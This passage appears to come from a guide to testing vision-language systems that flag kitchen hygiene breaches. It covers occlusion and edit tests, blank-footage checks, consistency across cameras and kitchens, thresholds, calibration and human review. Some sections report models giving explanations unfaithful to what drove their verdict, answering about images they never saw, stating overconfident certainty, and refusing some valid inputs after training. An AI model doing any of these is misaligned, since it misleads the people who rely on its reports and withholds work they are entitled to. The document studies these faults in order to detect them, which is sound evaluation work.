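On simulated videos of colliding objects, hiding the cited boxes overturned 9.7% of correct answers, compared with 4.5% for the random boxes. On videos of everyday life, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, so hiding the cited boxes had barely more effect than hiding the random ones. Yet in both cases the cited boxes generally sat on the objects the models had named, so a reviewer who checked only their position would have noticed nothing wrong.

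This is partly because the models cited only a couple of frames, and the object was still visible in the others. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy hid the named object in every frame of the everyday videos, 10.2% of correct answers changed, compared with 5.5% for the control. In a kitchen test, the evaluator should likewise cover the cook's head for the whole clip.

Hiding the relevant area can have a much larger effect in a still image with one small object to find. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model answered 37.0% of questions correctly with the relevant area hidden and 59.2% with an equal area hidden elsewhere. The gap was widest when the relevant area was tiny. The cook's head in the earlier example, 80 pixels across, would fill about 0.3% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image, so a system that uses the head should show a clear gap.

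Suppose the canteen chain takes the 114 correct hair alerts from its test of 120 breaches and reruns the clips with a black patch over the cook's head. The system withdraws 103 of the alerts, or 90%. When the patch covers an equal area elsewhere in the image, the system withdraws six, or 5%. The 85-percentage-point gap is strong evidence that the alerts depend on the cook's head. The evaluator should then watch the 11 clips in which the alert survived with the head covered. The system may be treating the black patch as dark hair, or it may have learned to associate certain canteens with bare heads.

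### Editing the decisive detail

Hiding the head shows that the system's finding depends on the head being visible, but not that the system can distinguish a covered head from a bare one. To test that, the evaluator changes only whether the head is covered.

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, automated this for 300 pairs of images and questions. They asked a model for an answer and an explanation, and a second model listed the visual details that the explanation relied on. An image editor changed one of those details, and software checked that the change was mostly confined to the right part of the image. They then asked the first model the question again, and another model judged whether the new answer and explanation fitted the edited image. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models tested, gave a consistent answer and explanation only 60% of the time.

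An unchanged answer can be correct. If an alert cites both a bare head and a loose ponytail, and the editor ties up the ponytail, the alert should stay because the head is still bare, but the new explanation should no longer mention a loose ponytail. Ding and colleagues caution that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency, and does not prove that the explanation describes how the model works.

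An explanation can also leave out something that influenced the verdict. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes or recolours an object and records whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that object. For example, the explanation for a hair alert is incomplete if it never mentions a mop in the background but removing the mop makes the alert disappear.

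The evaluator also needs edits that should not affect the verdict, because a system that changes its verdict after every edit would pass the other tests. Li and Liu found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of their 11 models at moving from caution to a normal answer once they had removed the danger, which it did in 58.4% of cases. But it was the worst at making the right decision when the edit should not have mattered, which it did in 62.4% of cases.

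Edited images can contain small flaws that influence the result, and Li and Liu consider changes to a whole scene less reliable than local ones. Kitchen operators, unlike researchers working with public images, have the simpler option of filming both versions instead of editing. A cook can stand at the bench for a minute with a hairnet on and a minute with it off, under the same camera and light, while handling food that nobody will eat. Twenty canteens could each film a few such pairs in an afternoon.

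### Swapping or removing the footage

Some models will describe an image they never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models on six sets of visual questions without the images. In every case, the models' accuracy without images was greater than the additional accuracy they gained from seeing them. A benchmark score can therefore depend more on guessing from the question than on examining the image.

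FoodMonitor may be open to this kind of guessing because it has 278 labelled waste-disposal violations in 477 clips, and alerts about the kitchen need no location. A model that wrote "the waste bin has no lid" for every clip could be right up to 58% of the time without using the footage, if each violation were a missing lid in a different clip. The best model's precision for kitchen alerts was 57%. The guess's real success rate is probably much lower, but Xu and colleagues give no score for blank footage that would confirm this. An evaluator should run the whole test once with black frames and report that score next to the normal one.

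A wrong image of the same kind is a harder test than a blank one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to refuse when the image did not match the question. The training made the models refuse some valid images, but it eliminated invented answers to blank images. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images from the same field. For a kitchen system, the evaluator should therefore swap in footage from the same camera on another day, when the same cook wore a hairnet. If the system still raises the alert, it is probably responding to the kitchen or the cook's build rather than the hair.

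A box drawn around the evidence for a finding does not guarantee that the evidence is there. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested a model that marks the image regions relevant to a question and found that it occasionally marked regions in blank or unrelated images.

A prompt to the shift manager only needs the right verdict and the right cook, because the manager can look across the room to check. For a draft audit finding, the chain should also require that the fact behind the verdict be true, and it should not let a check item draft findings if it still raises alerts when the cook's head is hidden.

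## Testing consistency across kitchens, cameras and repeated checks

A system can flag a bare head for the right reason and still miss the same head the next day, after someone has knocked the camera or steam from a pot has clouded its view. Scores from one set of clips do not show how often this will happen. The canteen chain can find out by running the same clip again, filming one scene under several conditions, and testing the system on kitchens, cameras and seasons that its developers never used.

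### Which differences should change the verdict

Two images of the same hygiene lapse can look very different. A fixed camera shows the whole bench from several metres above, and its recorder compresses the video, which blurs fine detail such as the mesh of a hairnet. A manager's phone photo is closer and sharper, but the manager chooses what to include, so it may show the cook's head and leave out the food. Images from the same kitchen also vary during a shift as steam, glare and crowding change.

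The camera's angle alone can change how often a model detects each hand. Zhong, Reibman and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Computer-Vision Application*, placed two cameras on either side of a sink and ran software that locates body joints. From one camera, the software found the person's left hand in 98% of frames and the right hand in 56%. From the other, it found the left hand in 53% and the right hand in 99%. A rule about wearing gloves on both hands would be hard to check from either camera alone.

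The verdict should change if the facts that matter under the rule change. It should become "not judged" if the evidence disappears, and otherwise it should stay the same. To find out whether the evidence has disappeared, the evaluator can show the footage to trained people. For the hair rule, the list might look like this:

| Difference between two clips | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
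| The cook moves to the till and serves only wrapped food | The breach disappears, because the rule exempts this work |
| Steam or another cook hides the head throughout | Becomes "not judged" |
| Heavier compression, with the hair still plain to a trained person | Stays the same |
| A new camera angle, with the head still in view | Stays the same |
| A different uniform | Stays the same, if the hair is no more or less covered |
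| The rule in new words with the same meaning | Stays the same |
| An amended rule that also requires beard restraints | Changes for a cook with an uncovered beard |

Cuisine should affect some verdicts but not others. The verdict on hair should be the same over a wok as over a salad. But to apply a rule that separates raw from ready-to-eat food, a model needs information about the dish. A cook slicing salmon for sashimi is handling ready-to-eat food, while one making the same cuts before frying is handling raw fish.

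### Running the same clip again

A detector running on one computer normally draws the same boxes on the same frame every time, but a vision-language model may give different answers about the same frame because many services choose its words partly at random. Turning this randomness off reduces the variation but does not always eliminate it. A busy server groups requests differently as load changes, and the resulting rounding differences can change the answer when two options score almost equally.

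The evaluator measures the variation by sending identical frames, rule text and settings several times and counting the clips whose verdict changes. Ten runs catch much more of this variation than three. If the system flags a particular breach 90% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, so the clip will usually look stable, but ten runs will all agree only 35% of the time.

The test needs borderline clips, such as those showing hairnets that have ridden up, because almost any system appears consistent on easy ones. Testers should report the number of changed verdicts alongside sensitivity and specificity, since a system that labels every clip "compliant" would never change a verdict.

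When verdicts vary between runs, people may be tempted to try again. If the model catches a breach 90% of the time, a manager who submits the same clip five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one clean result. The chain should therefore log every run and decide in advance which one counts. It could also run each clip three times and take the majority verdict, which would raise the chance of catching the breach to 97%. But voting triples the computation and doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

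The evaluator can make the test harder by rewording the rule without changing its meaning. *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of LLaVA, a small open vision-language model, which was asked whether images complied with safety rules. Replacing "according to" with "against" in the instructions raised its accuracy from 39.1% to 46.5%. The test had 1,500 pairs of an image and a rule, so the new wording produced a net gain of 110 correct answers and changed at least that many verdicts. Accuracy reached 66.5% with much fuller instructions to consider whether the rule applied and to think before answering.

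LLaVA is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may well be less sensitive to wording. A buyer can easily check this by having a hygiene manager word each rule five ways without changing its meaning, then counting the clips on which the verdicts differ. The wording the chain adopts becomes part of the system, which needs a new test if that wording is later edited.

### Filming one scene from several views

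The chain needs new recordings to test whether verdicts hold when the picture changes, because rerunning a clip only repeats the same picture. It can extend the paired one-minute clips it films to test the hair rule, one with a hairnet and one without. The bench camera, a second camera and a phone all record the cook, who then repeats both clips with a pan boiling below the lens, and again under the evening lights. If the verdict on either clip changes across these recordings, the view or the conditions are the most likely cause, because the cook and the task stay the same.

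Software can simulate some conditions by altering existing clips. Compressing a clip to the quality that a canteen's network allows closely reproduces the real loss of quality. A blur filter simulates steam poorly because steam drifts across the scene and settles on the lens.

The minute of footage with a hairnet is as important as the minute without one. If glare made the system flag every head, it would still catch every cook without a hairnet, and only the clips with hairnets would reveal the fault.

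The evaluator should then count how often the system is right about a scene from every view, because separate averages hide this. Suppose it is right about 95% of scenes from each of four views. If the errors are independent, the share of scenes it gets right from all four is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

So about 19% of scenes would have a wrong verdict from at least one view. In practice, the views tend to be wrong on the same scenes. For example, a black cap over dark hair may look like a bare head from every side. The table shows the effect of this overlap across 1,000 scenes. In every row, each view gives the correct verdict on about 950 of them.

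| How the errors fall | Scenes right from all four views | Scenes wrong from all four views |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same scene | 800 | 0 |
| Independently | 815 | Fewer than 1 |
| 30 scenes defeat every view; other errors are independent | 892 | 30 |
| Always on the same scenes | 950 | 50 |

Correlated errors make the system look more consistent, but they make extra cameras less useful as a safeguard. If four cameras are each wrong about one scene in 20, all four would be wrong about one scene in 160,000 if their errors were independent, but about one in 20 if their errors always coincided. A buyer who pays for a second camera to catch what the first one misses should ask how often both miss the same breach.

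Extra cameras can also increase false alerts. If each of the four cameras wrongly flags 5% of compliant scenes, their errors are independent, and an alert from any one camera counts, the system would wrongly flag about 19% of compliant scenes.

### Holding out workers, cameras, kitchens and seasons

Staged scenes still come from kitchens that the chain chose and lit for the purpose. External validation uses ordinary footage from a group of workers, a camera, a kitchen or a season that was not used to build the system. Success with one of these does not establish success with another, because a model can rely on different shortcuts. A model that has learned the background of a particular kitchen may do well with a newly hired cook there but fail in the next building. If it has learned the chain's uniform instead, it may pass in all 40 canteens but fail when the chain changes its uniform supplier.

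| New in the test | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Cooks hired after training ended | Other kitchens and cameras |
| Camera | A different model above a familiar bench | Other kitchens and camera positions |
| Kitchen | A canteen kept out of training | Other chains, camera models and seasons |
| Season | December footage, after training on summer footage | Kitchens the system has never seen |
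| Rule | A jewellery rule written after training ended | Whether the model can see a ring from that distance |

Bittsánszky and colleagues consider validation in a single plant insufficient, and they rate studies that cover several shifts, days or plants most highly. However, testing over three shifts in one plant does not show how a system performs in a second plant, nor does testing in three plants on one afternoon show how it performs on the night shift.

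If the canteen chain filmed all 20 of its test canteens in May with one model of camera, good results would support using the system in its other canteens in similar conditions. They would provide little evidence of how the system performs in December, when the evening shift works in the dark and there is more soup on the stove. The chain could test the system on archived winter footage instead of waiting several months. It could also fit a different camera in a few canteens for a month while leaving the old one running. If it changed the camera and the season together and accuracy fell, it would not know which change caused the drop.

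### The Purdue handwashing study

Zhong and colleagues at Purdue University showed how large the fall can be. On five days, they filmed 23 students washing their hands before a cooking class, using one camera in one room and two in another. They trained a separate standard image classifier on each camera's footage to distinguish four actions: touching the tap, applying soap, rubbing the hands with water, and rubbing them without water. They then tested each model on clips from all three cameras.

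| Model trained on | Tested on room 1 | Tested on room 2, camera 1 | Tested on room 2, camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 91.7% | 5.9% | 30.2% |
| Room 2, camera 1 | 33.3% | 97.1% | 43.4% |
| Room 2, camera 2 | 56.7% | 73.5% | 98.1% |

Every model was more than 90% accurate on the camera it was trained on. On another camera in the same room, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 43.4% for one model and from 98.1% to 73.5% for the other. The lowest score, 5.9%, was two correct clips out of 34. Random guessing among four actions would get about a quarter right, so that model had learned cues that were misleading in the second room.

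The first room's model may have used a bottle of hand sanitiser as one cue. A map of the pixels that most influenced it highlighted the bottle and the tap as well as the hands and the water. When Zhong and colleagues covered the bottle, the model's score for rubbing hands with water fell by 2.32 points, compared with 0.55 for a model from the second room. But the verdicts did not change, so someone who tested only in the first room and looked only at verdicts would have missed the problem.

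Zhong and colleagues then redesigned the system so that different parts used body joints, movement, the outline of the hands and the area around the running water. On continuous video from cameras it had not been trained on, the system correctly classified an average of 63% of frames, up from 26%. The model trained in the first room did worse in that room, falling from 85.8% to 74.9%.

People had marked the sink, tap and soap by hand for each camera, and part of the system had adapted to unlabelled footage from the new view, so even the improved figures do not show how the system would perform in an unknown kitchen without this preparation. *Robust hand hygiene monitoring for food safety using hand images* (Ju, Reibman and Deering, 2023) pursued the same idea by removing the background and keeping the hands, and reported an improvement of over 20% in accuracy on completely unseen data.

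The Purdue models are old and were trained on very little footage. A current vision-language model has trained on far more varied images and may lose much less accuracy when the camera moves. But in 2021, a score above 90% from one camera was almost no help in predicting the score from another. A vendor who claims that results now carry over between cameras can run the same test on a customer's cameras.

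### Where the hospital figures of 95% and 56% come from

Researchers have studied automatic hand-hygiene monitoring for longer in hospitals than in kitchens. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and classed only one as a broader real-world implementation. Its abstract reports that computer vision accuracy dropped from 95% in "setting-specific ICU models" to 56% in generalisable ones. A reader could easily take this as a drop in accuracy between one hospital and another.

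Both figures come from one study of intensive-care footage, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), *Exploiting CCTV Cameras for Hand Hygiene Recognition in ICU*. Lin and colleagues write in the body of their review that the 95% applies to models trained on particular staff members, and the 56% to models meant to work for anyone. They attribute the gap to differences in palm size and washing habits. The comparison therefore concerns new people and does not show how either model would perform in another hospital.

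The evidence is also limited because the study's 12,036 samples came from only eight nurses. The result is still a useful warning for kitchens, where staff change often. A system trained on this year's cooks could perform worse on next year's, even with the same camera over the same sink. The effect is probably smaller for detecting hairnets, which look much the same on everyone, than for judging how people rub their hands.

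Lin and colleagues also describe a study that did test models in new places. Across several collections of handwashing video, the models performed much worse on hospital footage than on simpler material, and they failed on real-life videos from outside their training data.

### Written rules in unfamiliar scenes

Vision-language models may avoid some of this because they take rules in writing. Ng and colleagues built CompliVision to test whether they do. It has 3,006 stock photographs of traffic, building sites and warehouses. For each photograph, people labelled each of five sets of safety rules as complied with, violated or not applicable, which gave 15,030 labels.

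With a basic instruction and no extra training, LLaVA was right 60.4% of the time on traffic, 39.8% on construction and 39.0% on warehouses. "Not applicable" is the correct answer for about 59% of the traffic pairs, 67% of the construction pairs and 56% of the warehouse pairs. A program that always gave that answer would have roughly matched LLaVA on traffic and easily beaten it on the other two, but it would never find a violation. A report should therefore give the results for each label separately. A kitchen test has the same problem, because most rules do not apply to most clips.

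After training on about 4,000 labelled pairs in each field, the model reached 89.6%, 90.6% and 83.2%. Ng and colleagues got similar or better results with 1,054 to 1,362 human labels per field. They asked people to label only the pairs on which the model was unsure or gave conflicting answers, and let the model label the rest. A kitchen operator could adapt a system in the same way with a modest amount of human labelling.

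However, the trained model's scores do not show that it could handle an unfamiliar site, because the test photographs came from the same stock collections as the training photographs and covered the same types of rule. Ng and colleagues removed clauses containing words such as "except" and "unless" to make the rules clearer, but the Food Code's hair and bare-hand rules depend on their exceptions. They also shrank every photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. At that size, the cook's head in the earlier example would be about 14 pixels wide instead of 80, and a hairnet could vanish.

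CompliVision contains no kitchens, so its results cannot be used to predict how well a model will apply a hygiene rule, but its method would work well for kitchen inspection. An evaluator could write a rule the developer has never seen and label clips from kitchens kept out of training as compliant, in breach or not applicable. The evaluator could then compare the model's score with the score from always giving the most common answer.

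### Reporting the worst canteen

Along with the average, the chain should list the results for every canteen, identify the worst one, and give the number of cases used to calculate each figure.

A poor result at one site may be due to chance. The chain's hair test had 120 breaches, or about six per canteen. If the system's true sensitivity were 95% in every canteen and its misses were independent, there would still be a 49% chance of two or more misses out of six in at least one canteen, a measured sensitivity of 67% or less. The evaluator should collect new breaches at the worst site and test again. If the second result is also poor, the fault is probably local, such as a camera that hangs too high. The evaluator should keep the first result in the report either way.

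### Unequal errors between groups of workers

The chain should also compare results between groups of workers. A headscarf or turban that holds the hair in place does the job of a hairnet, and the chain's labelling criteria should say so. A model that has learned mainly from white nets and paper caps may nevertheless flag it. In this invented breakdown, the chain's hair item keeps its overall specificity of 98%:

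| Head covering | Compliant clips | False alerts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairnet or cap | 3,800 | 38 | 99% |
| Headscarf or turban | 200 | 42 | 79% |
| All | 4,000 | 80 | 98% |

Cooks in headscarves and turbans appear in 5% of the clips but receive more than half of the false alerts. Over four hours at the bench, or 240 one-minute clips, a compliant cook would get two or three false alerts in a hairnet and about 50 in a headscarf. The average does not show this difference, and a manager who sees only a weekly total for each cook might conclude that one of them keeps breaking the rule.

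Other groups may face similar problems for less obvious reasons. In the studies Lin and colleagues reviewed, one handwashing system worked less well for left-handed users, and another's performance could vary when gloves were close to skin colour. Few of the studies formally compared groups. Lin and colleagues want future studies to report sensitivity, specificity and false-alarm rates by staff role, setting and camera view, along with calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The Purdue study could not compare head coverings because all 23 students wore the same kind of cap.

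The evaluator should compare error rates rather than numbers of alerts, since people who spend more time at the bench will receive more alerts. Where possible, the evaluator should compare workers in the same kitchens. If most of the cooks in headscarves work in two dim canteens, for example, the lighting may be the real cause of a difference in error rates. The evaluator should also report the number of workers in each group as well as the number of clips. Labellers need to record only the type of head covering and should never record the cook's religion.

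If few cooks in headscarves or turbans appear in ordinary footage, the chain can pay volunteers for more. Nobody should have to uncover their hair for the test, and a hairpiece can stand in for loose strands. Because the hair item has a specificity of 79% for these cooks, the chain should stop it from drafting findings about them until the developer has trained the model on more of these coverings and the model has passed a new test on people not included in earlier training or testing.

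## Choosing thresholds and sending doubtful cases to people

Retraining will not remove every error, so the canteen chain also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the system sends an alert, and who reviews the cases the system cannot settle. Most vision systems give each clip a score that rises with the evidence for a breach. The *threshold* is the lowest score that triggers an alert. Lowering it catches more breaches but produces more false alerts.

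### A day's alerts at three thresholds

Suppose the chain's 40 bench cameras record 10,000 one-minute clips of food preparation a day, and 1% of them show uncovered hair. At the current threshold, the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Of the 100 clips with a breach, it flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 compliant clips, it wrongly flags 3%, or 297. Reviewers receive 387 alerts a day, of which 23% are correct. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, or most of a working day for two people.

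The table compares this result with two other thresholds and two other levels of prevalence. The accuracy figures are invented.

| Prevalence | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Low | 97% | 90% | 97 | 990 | 3 | 9% | 36 hours |
| 1% | Middle | 90% | 97% | 90 | 297 | 10 | 23% | 13 hours |
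| 1% | High | 75% | 99.5% | 75 | 50 | 25 | 60% | 4 hours |
| 0.1% | Middle | 90% | 97% | 9 | 300 | 1 | 3% | 10 hours |
| 5% | Middle | 90% | 97% | 450 | 285 | 50 | 61% | 25 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches seven more breaches but adds 23 hours of review, or more than three hours per extra breach. If the chain persuades nearly all its cooks to wear hairnets and breaches fall by nine tenths, review time drops only from 13 hours to 10, and almost every alert is false.

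The chain can reduce this work without changing the threshold by having the software merge repeated alerts about the same cook into one case.

Xu and Lu give a formula for comparing thresholds by cost:

expected cost per clip = cost of a miss × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + cost of a false alert × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

At a prevalence of 1%, the middle threshold is the best of the three if a miss is between about 17 and 99 times as bad as a false alert. The low threshold is better above that range, and the high threshold is better below it. Because the formula is meant for quality, not safety, it suits a hairnet prompt better than the rule on raw meat. Xu and Lu also want the threshold fixed before the final test.

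The chain can apply two thresholds to the same score. It might prompt shift managers at the middle threshold and draft audit findings only at the high one, where 60% of alerts are correct before human review.

A threshold can also shift work to more senior people instead of removing it. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and disagreements go to arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the independent human readings but increased arbitration by 38%. In another evaluation, AI cut human readings by 41% and raised arbitration by 11% unless the researchers tuned the threshold in advance.

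### Why a confidence score needs its own test

If a system's confidence is *calibrated*, about 80 of every 100 alerts with 80% confidence are correct. The evaluator can check this by sorting alerts into confidence bands and counting the correct ones in each.

The result holds only for the mix of clips in the test. Suppose half the clips in an enriched test set show a breach. With 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, about 97% of the system's alerts on that set are correct, so a developer might assign each alert 97% confidence. In kitchens where 1% of clips show a breach, only about 23% of the system's alerts would be correct.

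A calibrated score may still be useless for finding doubtful cases. If a system is right nine times in ten and gives every answer a confidence of 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the scores which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the *AUROC*, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

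An operator can get a confidence score from a vision-language model by asking it to state a number or by reading the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two methods on 100 photographs of dishes, which small models had to name from four options. Under severe glare, one model got 87% right. Its word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.91) than its stated confidence did (0.69).

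In severe darkness, neither was very useful. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while its average stated confidence was still 87%. The size of that fall is uncertain, because the same model scored 60% on equally dark photographs in Ferdous's *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026).

The second study also tested a threshold set in good conditions and then left unchanged, as it would be in a kitchen. Ferdous chose the word-probability threshold at which each model would answer 90% of clean photographs, then applied it to degraded ones. Under severe glare, a compressed model with 2 billion parameters still answered 65% of the photographs and was wrong on 12% of the full set. A compressed model with 7 billion parameters answered only 44% and got them all right. The test used small models and few photographs, but any buyer can repeat it with dim and glaring footage from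 their own kitchens.

Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence may not solve the problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the reasoning that came before a model's stated confidence. In 64% to 73% of cases, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely moved. After calibration training, that share rose to between 70% and 79%.

Some wrong answers will pass any confidence threshold. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the fifth of answers least sensitive to the image. For most models tested, 25% to 30% of these answers on the HallusionBench benchmark were wrong but had above-median confidence. People who check only doubtful cases would miss such errors, so they should also check a random sample of confident verdicts.

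### Three reasons to abstain

The remedy for an abstention depends on its cause. Xu and Lu recommend separate codes for failures of the view, mismatches with the conditions of the original tests, and ambiguous predictions. In the canteens, these might look as follows:

| Reason | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable view | Steam or a stack of trays hides the cook's head | The shift manager clears the view and checks the bench in person |
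| Unfamiliar setting | The canteen has introduced a type of cap that was not in the tests | The hygiene manager judges the clips until the system passes a test on the new caps |
| Ambiguous evidence | A hairnet has ridden up, and the score is close to the threshold | A trained reviewer watches the clip and applies the written criterion |

Each reason also needs its own detection method. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs, because the models' confidence scores were a poor guide to errors in dark images. Ordinary software can measure brightness and blur or detect a covered lens. It can recognise an unfamiliar setting by comparing a new image with those used in testing. For ambiguous evidence, the chain can refer every clip whose score falls in a band around the threshold.

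Asking a model to think again is a poor substitute for finding out why its answer is weak. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave one model the same general reasoning prompt for every question in a test of spatial relations. Its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 76.2% because the prompt turned many right answers wrong. When they matched the prompt to each answer's type of weakness, accuracy was 87.6%, almost the same as with no extra prompt.

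An obscured view must never count as a pass. Suppose steam hides the cook in 200 of 1,000 clips, and the system correctly finds 40 breaches in the other 800. The breach rate is 5% of the clips it could judge. Counting the hidden clips as compliant would lower the rate to 4%, and a canteen could then improve its record by letting more steam block the camera. The true rate across all 1,000 clips could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on how many of the hidden clips contain breaches. The report should therefore read "40 breaches in 800 clips judged; 200 not judged".

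### What referral removes and what it leaves

Referring doubtful cases helps only if they contain a large share of the errors. Suppose the system gets 60 of 1,000 clips wrong and refers 200 to people, including 44 of the 60. The other 800 clips contain 16 errors, so their error rate is 2% instead of 6%. If the 200 clips were chosen at random, they would contain only about 12 errors, and the error rate among the rest would still be about 6%.

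A vendor may quote the 2%, which leaves out the 200 clips referred to reviewers, who also make mistakes. If reviewers fail to correct a quarter of the 44 errors in those clips, 11 remain. If they also overturn 5% of the 156 correct verdicts, they add about eight more. The whole process then ends with 35 errors in 1,000 clips, or 3.5%, after nearly seven hours of review at two minutes a clip.

Real systems may concentrate their errors much less. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference*, Hariharan, Xu and Yan (2026) compared each new image with about 130,000 labelled ones. The system then accepted its answer, worded it cautiously or abstained. On 5,000 images from a general image collection, it answered 89% and its accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.9%. These percentages imply that it withheld about 213 of its 708 wrong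 answers and about 335 right ones, but still gave the other 495 wrong answers.

Some errors will survive review because the reviewer sees the same picture as the model. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, which concerns photographs of the eye, notes that arbitration can correct an AI error only if the human readers do not share it. The model and the hygiene manager may both miss a black cap over dark hair, and only someone in the kitchen can check whether the worker is wearing one.

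### A cautious system for sodium labels

South Africa's Regulation R214 limits the sodium in 13 categories of processed food. *A Conservative OCR-Enabled Workflow for R214 Sodium Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, September 2026) describes software that reads photographs of a package, identifies the product and its category, finds the sodium content per 100 g, and compares it with the limit. The software sends almost every doubtful case to people.

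The software passes or fails a product only if all of this evidence is clear. It marks products that fit none of the 13 categories as outside the regulation's scope and sends unclear cases to review. If a value looks implausible, the software reports the product as needing review but keeps the provisional verdict for auditors to see.

The software placed 290 of 442 products outside the scope, sent 139 to review, passed seven and failed six. People then checked 60 products, chosen to include regulated, uncertain and disputed cases. They passed or failed 47 of them. The software had passed or failed 13, and its result matched theirs on 12. Eight products had photographs with too little information for people to decide, and the software had not passed or failed any of those eight.

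Because of this caution, the software failed only six of the 60 products, while people found 21 over the sodium limit. Most of those 21 were therefore in the review pile, and if nobody works through it, they in effect pass.

Nagayi and colleagues also ran a vision-language model on its own, which sent only 31 of the 442 products to review and placed 387 outside the scope. In the sample of 60, it placed 16 outside the scope, while the people placed five there. A kitchen system can make the same mistake, for instance by treating a cook as a till worker and deciding that a rule does not apply. People should therefore check a sample of the "does not apply" verdicts as well as the passes, because nobody would otherwise review them.

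### Who answers, how fast, and what happens if nobody does

Severity should come before confidence in deciding which cases people see first. A doubtful alert about raw chicken deserves attention before a near-certain one about a hairnet. The chain might use these routes, which stay within its intended-use statement:

| Case | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook goes from raw meat to ready-to-eat food without visiting the sink, even at a low score | Shift manager, at the bench | 5 minutes | The deputy gets the alert, and the food stays off the counter |
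| Handwashing sink blocked, high score | Shift manager | 15 minutes | The deputy gets the alert |
| Hair uncovered, high score | Shift manager for the prompt; hygiene manager for the draft finding | 10 minutes for the prompt; two working days for the draft | The log shows the prompt as unanswered, and the draft lapses |
| Hair possibly uncovered, score near the threshold | Trained reviewer | One working day | The clip stays "undecided" and counts as neither a breach nor a pass |
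| No usable view for 15 minutes | Shift manager | 15 minutes | The log shows "not judged", and the hygiene manager plans a visit |

Each role needs a named person on the rota for every shift, because an alert sent to a shared inbox may go unanswered while everyone assumes someone else has dealt with it.

Until someone reviews a doubtful case, the default should protect both the diner and the person accused, so food and records need different defaults. Xu and Lu would hold a product under the normal control procedure until someone resolves its case. A draft finding on a worker's record, however, should not become final just because the hygiene manager was away. An unanswered case may go to someone more senior, as in India's railway kitchens, but it should be labelled "unreviewed".

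Time limits also depend on how many alerts the reviewers can handle. If 387 arrive each day and the reviewers can check 300, the backlog grows by 87 a day and reaches 870 after two working weeks. The chain would do better to raise the threshold for hair alerts, and record the change, than to let reviewers rush.

Bittsánszky and colleagues look for a similar chain of responsibility in digital HACCP systems. They write that a mature system makes clear which signal triggers an alert, who approves the response, how staff record the correction and how someone later verifies it.

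### How well reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Sending a false alert to a person helps only if that person rejects it. They may accept it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The best measurements of this bias come from medical imaging and factory inspection, not kitchens.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reviewers of hair alerts would probably do better, because the radiologists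 had to choose a category on a standard scale, which is a finer judgement than whether a cook's hair is covered.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall.

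Experience seems to protect people from false alarms in particular. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. A new shift manager may therefore be the wrong person to confirm draft findings.

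People do not always trust AI too much. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a colleague), because the AI's threshold produced too many false positives.

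The design of the review screen matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If confirming an alert takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, the chain will probably record more false findings.

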